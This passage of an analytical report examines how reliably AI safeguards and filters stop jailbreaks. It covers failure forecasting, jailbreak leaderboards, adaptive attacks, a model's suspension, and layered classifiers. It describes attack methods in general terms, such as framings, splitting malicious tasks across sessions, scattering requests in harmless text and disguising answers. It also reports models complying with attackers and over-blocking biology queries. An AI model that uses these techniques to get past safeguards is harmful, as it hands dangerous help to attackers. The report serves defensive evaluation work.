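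Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts can be too low on real prompts as well. They took toxic prompts from WildChat and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with a word on a list of offensive terms. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The first word of a reply is a crude sign of harm, but the result shows that a company can't count on the method's upward bias as a safety margin. In a separate analysis of four other scores on WildChat conversations, the average error was positive for some scores and negative for others.

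### Different queries and determined attackers

The method assumes that the test queries and the queries in use come from the same distribution. The tail is especially sensitive to this assumption. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have arbitrarily different worst cases in a large enough sample. In one of their experiments, the typical forecast error roughly doubled when the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the other families.

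Jones and colleagues suggest building the test set from past traffic or a small trial release. They also propose running the forecast continuously on live queries, so that a company could update it as users change their behaviour and estimate how much longer it can run the system at low risk. This would help with gradual changes, but a new jailbreak could still spread within a day, before the forecast had been updated.

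The simulated attackers also wrote every query without seeing the model's responses. Someone who revises each query after studying the last refusal isn't drawing at random from a fixed population, so their n queries may reach much further into the tail than n queries from the test distribution.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set. They use the test set to forecast the worst results in the deployment set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

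Training a model to make its failures more predictable is risky because the model can also become predictable by failing more often. Training without any safeguard against this, and with the same split throughout, reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest failure probability on new prompts from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the training therefore ignores any adjustment that would raise a prompt's score.

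The test used a game in which a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, holds a one-token password that it must not reveal. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract the password, and 0.32% were attacks that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of the optimised attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The training being tested cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, making the error itself nearly eight times smaller. Ordinary training to reduce leaks cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

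The score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. In a harder version of the game, with a larger model, the researchers checked 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

The effect on WildChat prompts was much smaller. A gentler version of the training, designed to change the model as little as possible, cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical forecast error was still more than half its previous size. The training also requires a deployment-sized set of prompts that already includes the rare type of failure. It can make forecasts more reliable for kinds of attack the developer knows about, but Schwarzer and Niekum tested new sets only of the kinds they had trained on, or under shifts they could sample in training, and the training would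 not include a type of attack that nobody has thought of.

### Would it work on a filter's scores?

All these forecasts concern a model's responses. A trained classifier or probe practically always gives the same verdict on a given input, so the probability p that it passes the input is either 0 or 1, and −log(−log p) is infinite at both values. A tester would have to extrapolate the filter's own scores instead.

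In the natural version for a filter, the tester would use only harmful inputs and examine the lowest scores, because the filter misses any that score below its threshold. The tester would convert each score to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, and fit a line to the logarithm of the share of harmful inputs that score below each value. Extending the line down to the threshold forecasts the miss rate. This takes much less computation than estimating elicitation probabilities, because each input needs only one score.

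In a hypothetical test, a filter catches all 1,000 harmful inputs. Its threshold is a score of 0.5, or log-odds of 0. The lowest log-odds among the inputs is 3 and the tenth-lowest is 4, so the share of inputs at or below a given value falls tenfold over that point, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If that trend continues down to the threshold, the filter misses 1 in a million harmful inputs. The rule of three, which makes no assumption about the tail, gives only an upper bound on the miss rate of about 3 in 1,000.

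The forecast of one in a million seems too low for filters. The detectors that Biswas tested gave most missed attacks scores close to zero, far below their thresholds, so the misses look more like a separate group than the end of a smooth tail. If 1 in 10,000 harmful inputs belongs to such a group, the true miss rate is at least 100 times the forecast, and a test of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no inputs from that group.

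A tester could avoid extrapolating the filter's scores by treating the model and its filters as one system. The elicitation probability would then be the chance that a harmful response to a given query reaches the user. This definition suits an output filter, but with an input filter every blocked query would have a probability of exactly zero, so the forecast would depend entirely on the queries that passed.

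No one appears to have published a test of either version on a language-model guardrail. In the closest work, Gruffaz and colleagues use extreme value theory to set a classifier's threshold for a miss rate lower than the available examples could demonstrate. They start from the most extreme harmful example and add a safety margin based on the spacing between the most extreme examples. With 100 harmful examples, the margin is about three times the average amount by which the ten most extreme exceed the eleventh.

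In tests on credit-card fraud, corruption cases and two medical screening datasets, the method generally compared well with other methods at clearing harmless cases while missing very few harmful ones. None of these datasets had more than 492 harmful cases, which is too few to confirm a miss rate far below 1 in 500. The method also assumes that the scores of harmful examples form a single cluster and that their labels are correct, and both assumptions are doubtful for guardrails. If testers label one harmless prompt as harmful and the filter rightly scores it near zero, the method will lower the threshold to catch that prompt, and the filter will then block a large share of ordinary messages.

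## What changes when attackers search for failures?

The estimates so far apply to inputs drawn from a population, such as a test set, a day's traffic or a generator of random prompts. An attacker who wants one particular answer instead chooses each input because it seems likely to work, and adjusts the next one after a refusal.

A combination lock shows how much this matters. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, and only one opens it. Trying them in random order takes about 5,000 attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, a random combination still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the lock, but someone can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 40 attempts.

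Attackers can use a filtered model's replies to guide their search, such as a partial answer or a refusal that objects to only one phrase. Even without this feedback, an attacker who knows what has worked on similar systems can find failures faster than random search would.

Against such a person, the useful measure is the cost or time needed to find an input that works. For random search,

expected cost = cost per attempt / share of inputs that work

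If 1 input in 10,000 works and each attempt costs 10 cents, an attacker who tries inputs at random spends $1,000 on average to find one that works. In a directed search, the average cost depends instead on the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that work, which varies with the attacker's skill as well as the filter. A cost estimate therefore applies only to a stated kind of attacker, just as a miss rate applies only to a stated distribution of inputs.

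### Random and expert search on the same models

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, compared the two kinds of search in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques include 23 ways of framing a harmful request, 21 additions to the prompt, 17 transformations of the text and 6 follow-up messages, and they can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

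The team tested 1,000 combinations that a program picked at random and 500 that an experienced tester put together. The harmful requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each of these five domains had 72 requests, half of them technical and half more general but openly harmful. Running every combination on every request for four models would have taken over two million attempts, so the team dropped weak combinations early.

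| Stage | Requests per domain | Success rate needed to continue or pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

A combination that passed the third stage in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak. Three automated judges assessed each response, which was a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on its subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list.

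| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 (6.3%) | 18 (1.8%) | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 (77%) | 231 (46%) | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | – | – |

The expert's combinations succeeded 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. The expert did not tailor them to any model, so this advantage came entirely from prior knowledge. The expert mostly reused a few techniques that had worked before and left out those that tend to fail. Both searches did best on the same models and domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses that random search found, rather than new ones.

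The costs cover only the model's usage fees, not the expert's time or the cost of obtaining FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

### What does "more than $14,200" mean?

To get the $58 and $278 figures, the team divided its spending on random search for each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 could be small variations on one idea. The report's appendix therefore also estimates the cost for a thrifty attacker seeking a single reliable jailbreak.

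This attacker tries each combination on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. They test the survivors on 103 requests in total, enough to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is

price per attempt × (8 + 95s) × (n / W) × R

Here s is the share of combinations that survive the first check, and n is the number of combinations in the test. W is the number of those combinations expected to pass both checks, so n/W is how many the attacker tries before finding one that works. R corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the successful combinations share no techniques and rises as they overlap.

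By this measure, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain, except in biology, where neither model has a finite estimate. The weakest domain can differ between the two measures. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists cyberattacks as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four domains with an estimate in the appendix.

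When no combination works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so the team replaces W with 3, using the rule of three. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 combinations where 5% survive the first check, the attacker would make 12.75 attempts per combination and try at least 333 combinations on average, or about 4,250 attempts. At 50 cents each, those attempts would cost roughly $2,100.

The published bound for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is $14,200 in every domain. Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much to find a universal jailbreak if one exists. This claim is too strong because the formula gives an average cost, not a minimum. If 0.3% of combinations worked, the most that the rule of three allows, an attacker who tried 100 combinations would have a 26% chance of success. The bound also assumes that the attacker searches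 this set of techniques at random, and someone with a better method could spend far less.

The appendix also lists $14,200 for Grok and Gemini in biology, and for an attacker who skips the first check. The formula should give different bounds in these cases, because prices differ between models and skipping the check adds attempts. So the $14,200 is probably a common ceiling on what the test could measure, not a price specific to Fable 5.

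FAR.AI claims that costs differ more than a hundredfold, but it compares this ceiling with Grok's $58 average, which comes from the other measure. By the appendix's measure, the ceiling is 69 to 139 times Grok's cost and 24 to 46 times Gemini's. The gap is still large, and the models ranked in the same order when the team varied the formula's settings.

### How many working combinations could remain?

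If none of 1,000 random draws succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. A model that passed this test could therefore still have up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations.

This figure assumes that every combination was equally likely to be drawn, but the team divided the draws about evenly among the 23 ways of framing a request. Each framing got about 43 draws, and no successes in 43 draws is compatible with a success rate of up to 7%. If one framing accounted for half of all valid combinations, over three million of them could work without the test being likely to detect it.

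The expert's 500 failures are stronger evidence. They suggest that expert combinations succeed at most about 0.6% of the time. If expertise multiplies the success rate by 12 on Fable 5, as it did on Grok, then random combinations succeed at most about 0.05% of the time, or 50,000 times in 100 million. Nobody can check that assumption until someone finds a combination that works on Fable 5.

The judges also missed some successes. The team had people label 600 responses, then reviewed every case where the people and the judges disagreed. After the review, the share of real successes that the judges missed was 24% overall and 33% in biology (34% before the review). The judges wrongly marked 2% of failed attempts as successes.

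If judges miss 33% of successful attacks, they could miss a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% bar. Across 72 requests, it would reach the bar only about 8% of the time if the judges' misses were independent. This might partly explain why Grok had no universal jailbreaks in biology.

But the same reasoning would predict very few universal jailbreaks in explosives, where the judges missed 27% of successes, yet the team found universal jailbreaks there for both Grok and Gemini. The judges probably miss fewer successes when a jailbreak works well, perhaps because the responses are more complete. The estimated miss rate in biology is also rough, since it is based on only 60 successful responses (95% interval 23% to 46%). The clean results in biology are weaker evidence than those in cyberattacks, where the judges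 missed 11%, but it is hard to say by how much.

Timm and colleagues used only prompts that were fixed in advance. They left out attacks that change in response to the model because running them on every request would have cost too much, but they acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-protected models.

### Hundreds of harmful answers from Fable 5

Another test, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), did use adaptive attacks. It tested Fable 5 and the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An open model with its refusal training removed wrote the attacks. A response counted as harmful if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, labeled it harmful.

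| Type of attack | Successes, Opus 4.8 | Successes, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search through many prompts, guided by the replies | 667 of 7,826 (8.5%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.0%) |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 333 of 4,346 (7.7%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.7%) |
| One persuasive rewrite, no feedback | 235 of 7,826 (3.0%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.4%) |
| Fixed disguises | 80 of 46,956 (0.2%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) |

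That makes 1,315 harmful responses from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5. In FAR.AI's test, neither model had a single universal jailbreak.

The results differ mainly because the two tests define failure differently. Franco counted a success whenever the attacker got a harmful answer to one request, using wording written for that request. FAR.AI required one fixed combination to work on at least three-quarters of the requests in a domain. A model that gave harmful answers to 5% of requests in every domain would produce hundreds of harmful answers in Franco's test but no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's.

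Opus 4.8 shows this most clearly, because it did fail in a domain that both teams tested. An attacker who repeatedly rewrote the cybersecurity requests got harmful answers to 18.5% of them. That failure rate is serious but far below 75%, even though the attacker could tailor the wording to each request.

Franco's and FAR.AI's tests of Fable 5 also covered partly different subjects. Only six of the 620 harmful answers in Franco's test concerned cybersecurity. Many more were about child safety, hate speech or misinformation, which FAR.AI didn't test. At least 107 came from a category that includes medical, legal and financial advice, where a bad answer is usually much less dangerous than instructions for a weapon. Franco's categories don't separate chemical or biological weapons from other subjects, so the two tests can't be compared on those weapons.

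The type of attack also mattered. The guided search succeeded on 393 requests to Fable 5, whereas six kinds of fixed disguise together succeeded on at most 17. FAR.AI's combinations were fixed too, though more elaborate. About half of the guided search's successes came at its first step, so the attacker often needed very little feedback.

The measured failure rate depends heavily on how many judges must agree. For the two attacks that Franco ran in full on all the models, Fable 5's failure rate was 4.5% if one judge's vote was enough, 2.7% if four votes were needed and 0.8% if all five were. Nobody checked a large sample by hand. The judges also saw only responses that a faster model had already flagged, so they could not catch any failures it missed.

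Fable 5 gave an empty reply to 44% of the attempts in those two attacks. Among the requests that the models answered, the guided search succeeded about equally often on Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%). Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage against this attack came from declining to engage. When estimating a user's risk, however, an empty reply counts as a success for the safeguards, whether the model or a filter produced it, so the 5.0% figure is the better estimate of residual failure.

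A model's ranking can change with the attack. A single persuasive rewrite succeeded on 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1, compared with 0.4% for the earlier Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker model for the Fable 5.1 test, which may explain part of the increase. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in a Cisco test of 15 commercial models, attacks over several messages succeeded 7.9% to 88.3% of the time, and single-message attacks 2.2% to 64.9%. The models ranked differently on the two kinds of attack.

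### Published defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that fixed tests overstate how well defences work. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96% with adapted attacks.

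Four of the defences were separate filters. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against ProtectAI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. ProtectAI's detector had caught 86% of the injections in Shire and Kim's fixed test, so that result gave little indication of how it would do against these attacks.

The attacker in these filter tests received the filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. The score shows whether a change has helped even when the filter still blocks the text. Most outsiders would see only that the text was blocked. But people did well with less information in a contest against some of the same defences. The more than 500 participants collectively succeeded on every task in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69%.

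Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Attacks in their test could therefore have a 90% success rate against both a filter that takes a minute of computing to defeat and one that takes a day. They also acknowledge that filters are useful against unskilled or opportunistic attackers.

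Published rates can fail to hold even when nobody adapts an attack to the defence. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defences that check or alter the input before the model answers. It used 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources, not tailored to the defences, on six open models. With no defence, the average attack success rate was 13.3%. The best defence lowered it to 10.7%, and two raised it, to 15.2% and 16.0%.

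Developers had mostly tested these defences on computer-generated attacks, which often contain near-gibberish strings. One defence randomly changes a few characters, which ruins such a string but leaves the meaning of an ordinary sentence intact. Another flags statistically unusual text, but it flagged nothing in 3,000 checks because the public jailbreaks were written in normal language.

Pratap and colleagues also report that in 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence, the attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. The evidence that these defences did harm is much weaker than the evidence that they gave little protection. The filter that flagged nothing can't have changed any outcome, yet one model's success rate was 24% without it and 11% with it, and another's was 0% without it and 5% with it. Differences of this size can therefore arise without any effect from a defence.

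### A narrow jailbreak and the suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, one jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Fable 5, a major commercial model. Anthropic had released it on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cyberdefence partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

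On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

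Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It also objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* points out that the safeguards were supposed to block this kind of use. Anthropic's explanation is that the request fell within its filters' safety margin of probably harmless requests.

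Both positions can be right, since the filter failed on a request it was meant to block and the failure may have added little danger. But most of the public evidence about the danger comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting the model back on sale.

The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms on ordinary coding. The 99% figure covers only that technique and doesn't measure how often a modified version would succeed or how long an attacker would need to find one. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, so its clean result applies to the model with the new filter.

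The episode also led Anthropic to draft a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak lets attackers do beyond what their existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first measure gets the lowest rating regardless of its other scores. On Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would probably get that rating.

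Measuring severity against existing tools makes sense for deciding what to fix first. By this measure, a jailbreak can become less severe without any change to the jailbroken model if a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards.

### How capable are real attackers?

Defenders reply that tests like these assume unusually strong attackers. They argue that most criminals can't run an automated search against a filter, that they have limited money, and that a company can close their accounts. If they are right, a filter can be useful even though a well-funded laboratory could defeat it.

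*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), from the security group Cisco Talos, describes records of prompts that attackers had left on computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. The researchers found no sophisticated jailbreaks or encoded text. In most cases, the attacker simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied.

This supports the claim that attackers have limited skill, but not the conclusion that safeguards will stop them, because simple methods were enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that some attackers also divided a malicious project among several sessions and files so that no single request looked harmful. A filter that scores one message at a time can't detect harm that appears only when the pieces are combined.

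Skill limited what the attackers could build. Novices produced malicious programs that ran but had few functions, and struggled to improve them. Experienced attackers got much more out of the same models. Jailbreaking a model is therefore only part of the work of an attack, and for some people it may be the easier part.

The records can't provide a failure rate because they come from attackers who were careless enough to expose them and who may be less skilled than the rest. People who gave up after a few refusals probably left fewer traces. Harmful and legitimate coding requests also look very similar, since security professionals write attack code too. Safeguards may do better against requests for biological weapons, which have fewer innocent explanations.

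Companies do identify some attackers. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), of Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts tied to real misuse, though a count of known cases can't show how many were missed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some of the attackers in the Talos study seemed to be using compromised business accounts and access tokens. An attacker who does this loses only a stolen account when banned, and someone else pays for the attempts.

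Attackers can also change models. Biasini describes an attacker who met resistance from one model and finished the task on another that had no safeguards. Someone who can't get past Fable 5's safeguards could find a universal jailbreak for Grok for about $58, by FAR.AI's estimates. Strong safeguards on one model therefore raise an attacker's costs only for tasks that more weakly protected models can't do.

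## How far do stricter settings and extra layers help?

The simplest way to make a filter miss less harmful use is to lower its threshold, but the filter then also blocks more harmless use. How worthwhile this is depends on how rare harmful use is.

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day (an exchange is a user's message and the model's answer) and 100 of them are harmful. The table shows three settings of one hypothetical filter.

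| Setting | Harm caught | False alarm rate | Catches | Misses | Harmless exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 0.01% | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.05% | 95 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Strict | 99% | 0.5% | 99 | 1 | 50,000 |

At the middle setting, the false alarm rate is 0.05%, but fewer than 2% of blocks are correct. Moving from the loose setting to the middle one adds about 270 wrongful blocks for each additional correct block, and moving from middle to strict adds about 11,000.

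If one miss does as much damage as M wrongful blocks, the company should block every exchange whose probability of being harmful is above 1/(M + 1). For help with a biological weapon, M could be in the millions, so it makes sense to block some exchanges that are almost certainly harmless. For a rude joke, M might be 1, and the filter should block the exchange only when it is more likely to be harmful than not.

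A lower threshold also does little about confident misses, which were the usual kind in Biswas's tests of open detectors.

### Where the false alarms fall

A filter can have a low average false alarm rate and still block one group of users constantly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. When it announced the August update, Anthropic explained that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards interfered. The filters blocked about 40% of the test, assuming that every blocked question counted as wrong and that easy and hard questions were equally likely to be blocked.

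A wrongful block harms the user less when a weaker model answers instead. On Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The gap is only a rough guide to what users lose, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas retraining can reduce both. Anthropic says that the biology filter it retrained in August still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests. Its announcement doesn't include a miss rate from before or after the retraining, so readers can't tell whether the 85% fall in diverted requests came partly from more misses.

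A hospital laboratory and an attacker can send identical requests, and no threshold on the text can separate them. Anthropic addresses this by vetting users. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology filters, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

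### Do layers multiply?

A company can also add a second filter. The chance that a harmful input gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A has missed)

If each filter misses 1% and their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.01%. If half of each filter's misses are shared, the pair misses 0.5%, so the second filter has halved the misses instead of cutting them a hundredfold. More generally, for two filters with the same miss rate m and a correlation ρ between their misses,

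P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two filters each miss 1% of harmful inputs and their misses have a correlation of only 0.1, together they miss 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent filters. Adding more filters may not help. If 0.5% of harmful inputs use a disguise that defeats every filter that reads the text, ten of these filters will still miss at least 0.5%.

A second filter can also add false alarms. If either filter can block an exchange and each has a false alarm rate of 0.05%, together they block up to 0.1% of harmless exchanges. A fair test therefore compares the pair with a single filter whose threshold gives the same combined false alarm rate.

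Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, shows that an extra layer can work unevenly. Anthropic sent harmful and harmless requests to several models, with no separate filter. It tested each model alone and then with the standing instructions from its claude.ai website, which include safety guidance.

| Model | Harmful requests, unsafe answers: alone | With instructions | Harmless requests refused: alone | With instructions |
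|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The instructions cut unsafe answers by a factor of 11 for Fable 5.1 but only 2.5 for Opus 5. Fable 5.1 did worst without the instructions and almost best with them, so testing the model alone was a poor guide to how the combination would perform. In many of its unsafe answers, Fable 5.1 refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail, often about illegal drugs. The instructions largely corrected this. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API don't have such instructions unless they write their own.

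### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's best-documented filters are its Constitutional Classifiers. A language model generates their training examples from a constitution, which is a written list of permitted and restricted content. In the 2025 version, Sharma and colleagues put one classifier on the input and another on the output.

Researchers invited 405 people to attack a model with prototype filters, for rewards of up to $15,000. Participants had to find one strategy that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unfiltered model would give, although some attackers did extract harmful information.

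The prototype refused many more ordinary requests than later versions did. The team then trained a more practical pair of classifiers to block information on chemical weapons. In automated tests with new jailbreaks, the model refused over 95% of attempts with these classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The paper's abstract reports the 0.38 points alongside thousands of hours of human attacks, but those attacks tested the prototype.

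### Judging the answer together with the question

Cunningham and colleagues attacked the two-classifier design further and found a weakness in each classifier. Attackers could get a request past the input classifier by scattering pieces of it through harmless text, and an answer past the output classifier by having the model disguise it so that it looked innocent to anyone who had not seen the question.

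Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that combined these methods and to 49% under another. Because the size of the drop depends on the disguise, attackers can keep looking for one that weakens the model less.

The team replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It scores the question first, then keeps scoring the answer as the model writes it, taking the question into account. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair.

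The team next built a two-stage cascade to reduce computation. A small classifier read every exchange and sent about 10% to a larger one, which decided whether to block. The small classifier could flag exchanges liberally because a flag alone didn't block anything. Together with other improvements, the cascade cut computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

A cascade has a weakness that two independent filters don't, because the second stage never sees what the first stage passes:

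P(miss) = P(first passes) + P(first escalates) × P(second passes | first escalated)

If the first stage misses 1% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 4% of those it receives, the cascade misses about 5%. The cascade always misses at least as many as its first stage, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests. They note that the first stage of OpenAI's biology filter instead checks only whether the subject is biology. That is easier than detecting a disguised harmful request.

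The final system, from January 2026, replaced the small classifier with a probe on the protected model's activations. For escalated exchanges, it adds 55% of the probe's log-odds score to 45% of the larger classifier's. The two work well together because their errors are less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. This is probably because the probe uses the protected model's own processing of the text.

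The team tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break earlier systems. With each setup tuned to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe and classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of ordinary classifiers. The team chose each pair's weights on the same test data, which slightly inflates the result, although equal weights did nearly as well. The correlation they report covers all attack attempts, including those both filters easily caught, so two filters could rank most attempts differently and still both miss a particular kind of attack.

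### Thirteen discoveries against one

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack all four designs. They counted a strategy as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unfiltered model's answers.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Discoveries per 100,000 queries (95% interval) | Computing, relative to the old pair | Live traffic refused |
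|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.2) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1 to 3.2) | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.1) | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01 to 2.8) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The intervals are exact Poisson intervals. If discoveries occur independently at a constant rate, and μ is the expected number in a test, the chance of exactly k discoveries is

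P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The ends of the interval follow from this formula as in a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval. For one discovery, the upper end solves e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, which gives μ = 5.57, or 2.8 per 100,000 queries.

The final system had the lowest discovery rate, 3.7 times lower than the old pair's, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. If the two systems were equally hard to break, there would still be a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 discoveries would fall among the final system's queries. The 95% interval for the ratio of the old pair's rate to the final system's runs from about 0.6 to more than 150, so the final system could be somewhat worse or far better. The claimed 2.2-fold improvement from the exchange classifier alone is also uncertain. If the rates were equal, a result at least that favourable would occur 25% of the time.

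Pooling the three newer systems gives a clearer result. Together they had 8 discoveries in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 4.5% of such comparisons. This is moderate evidence that judging the whole exchange helps, but little evidence about which of the three newer systems is best.

The uncertainty is greater than these intervals show, because one skilled attacker may find several related strategies, so discoveries aren't independent. The protected models also differed, and the team replaced four of the eight questions for the last two systems. Attackers on those systems had practice questions and grading guides, which probably made them more productive, so the counts may understate the improvement. The team counted only queries from people whose messages the filter refused more than 5% of the time, so the number of queries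 depends partly on the filter under test.

The evidence that the system now needs less compute is much stronger. If the old pair increased compute by roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the final system increases it by less than 1%. The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025, but its rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Most of the fall in refusals therefore came before the new designs, although the traffic was different too.

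### Discoveries are not successful queries

The chance that one query gets a harmful answer must be higher than the discovery rate of 1 in 198,000 queries. Most of those queries were steps in a search, a successful strategy counted only once however often it worked afterwards, and an attack that got answers to five of the eight questions didn't count at all. For someone who already has the successful strategy, the chance is far higher.

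Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, defined here as a strategy that answered all eight questions. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a rate as high as one discovery per 580 hours of similar work. The only serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is the longest minimum discovery time for any of their systems, but the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually take less time than a single discovery.

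The testers also have to resemble the attackers the company is worried about. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The filters on Fable 5.1

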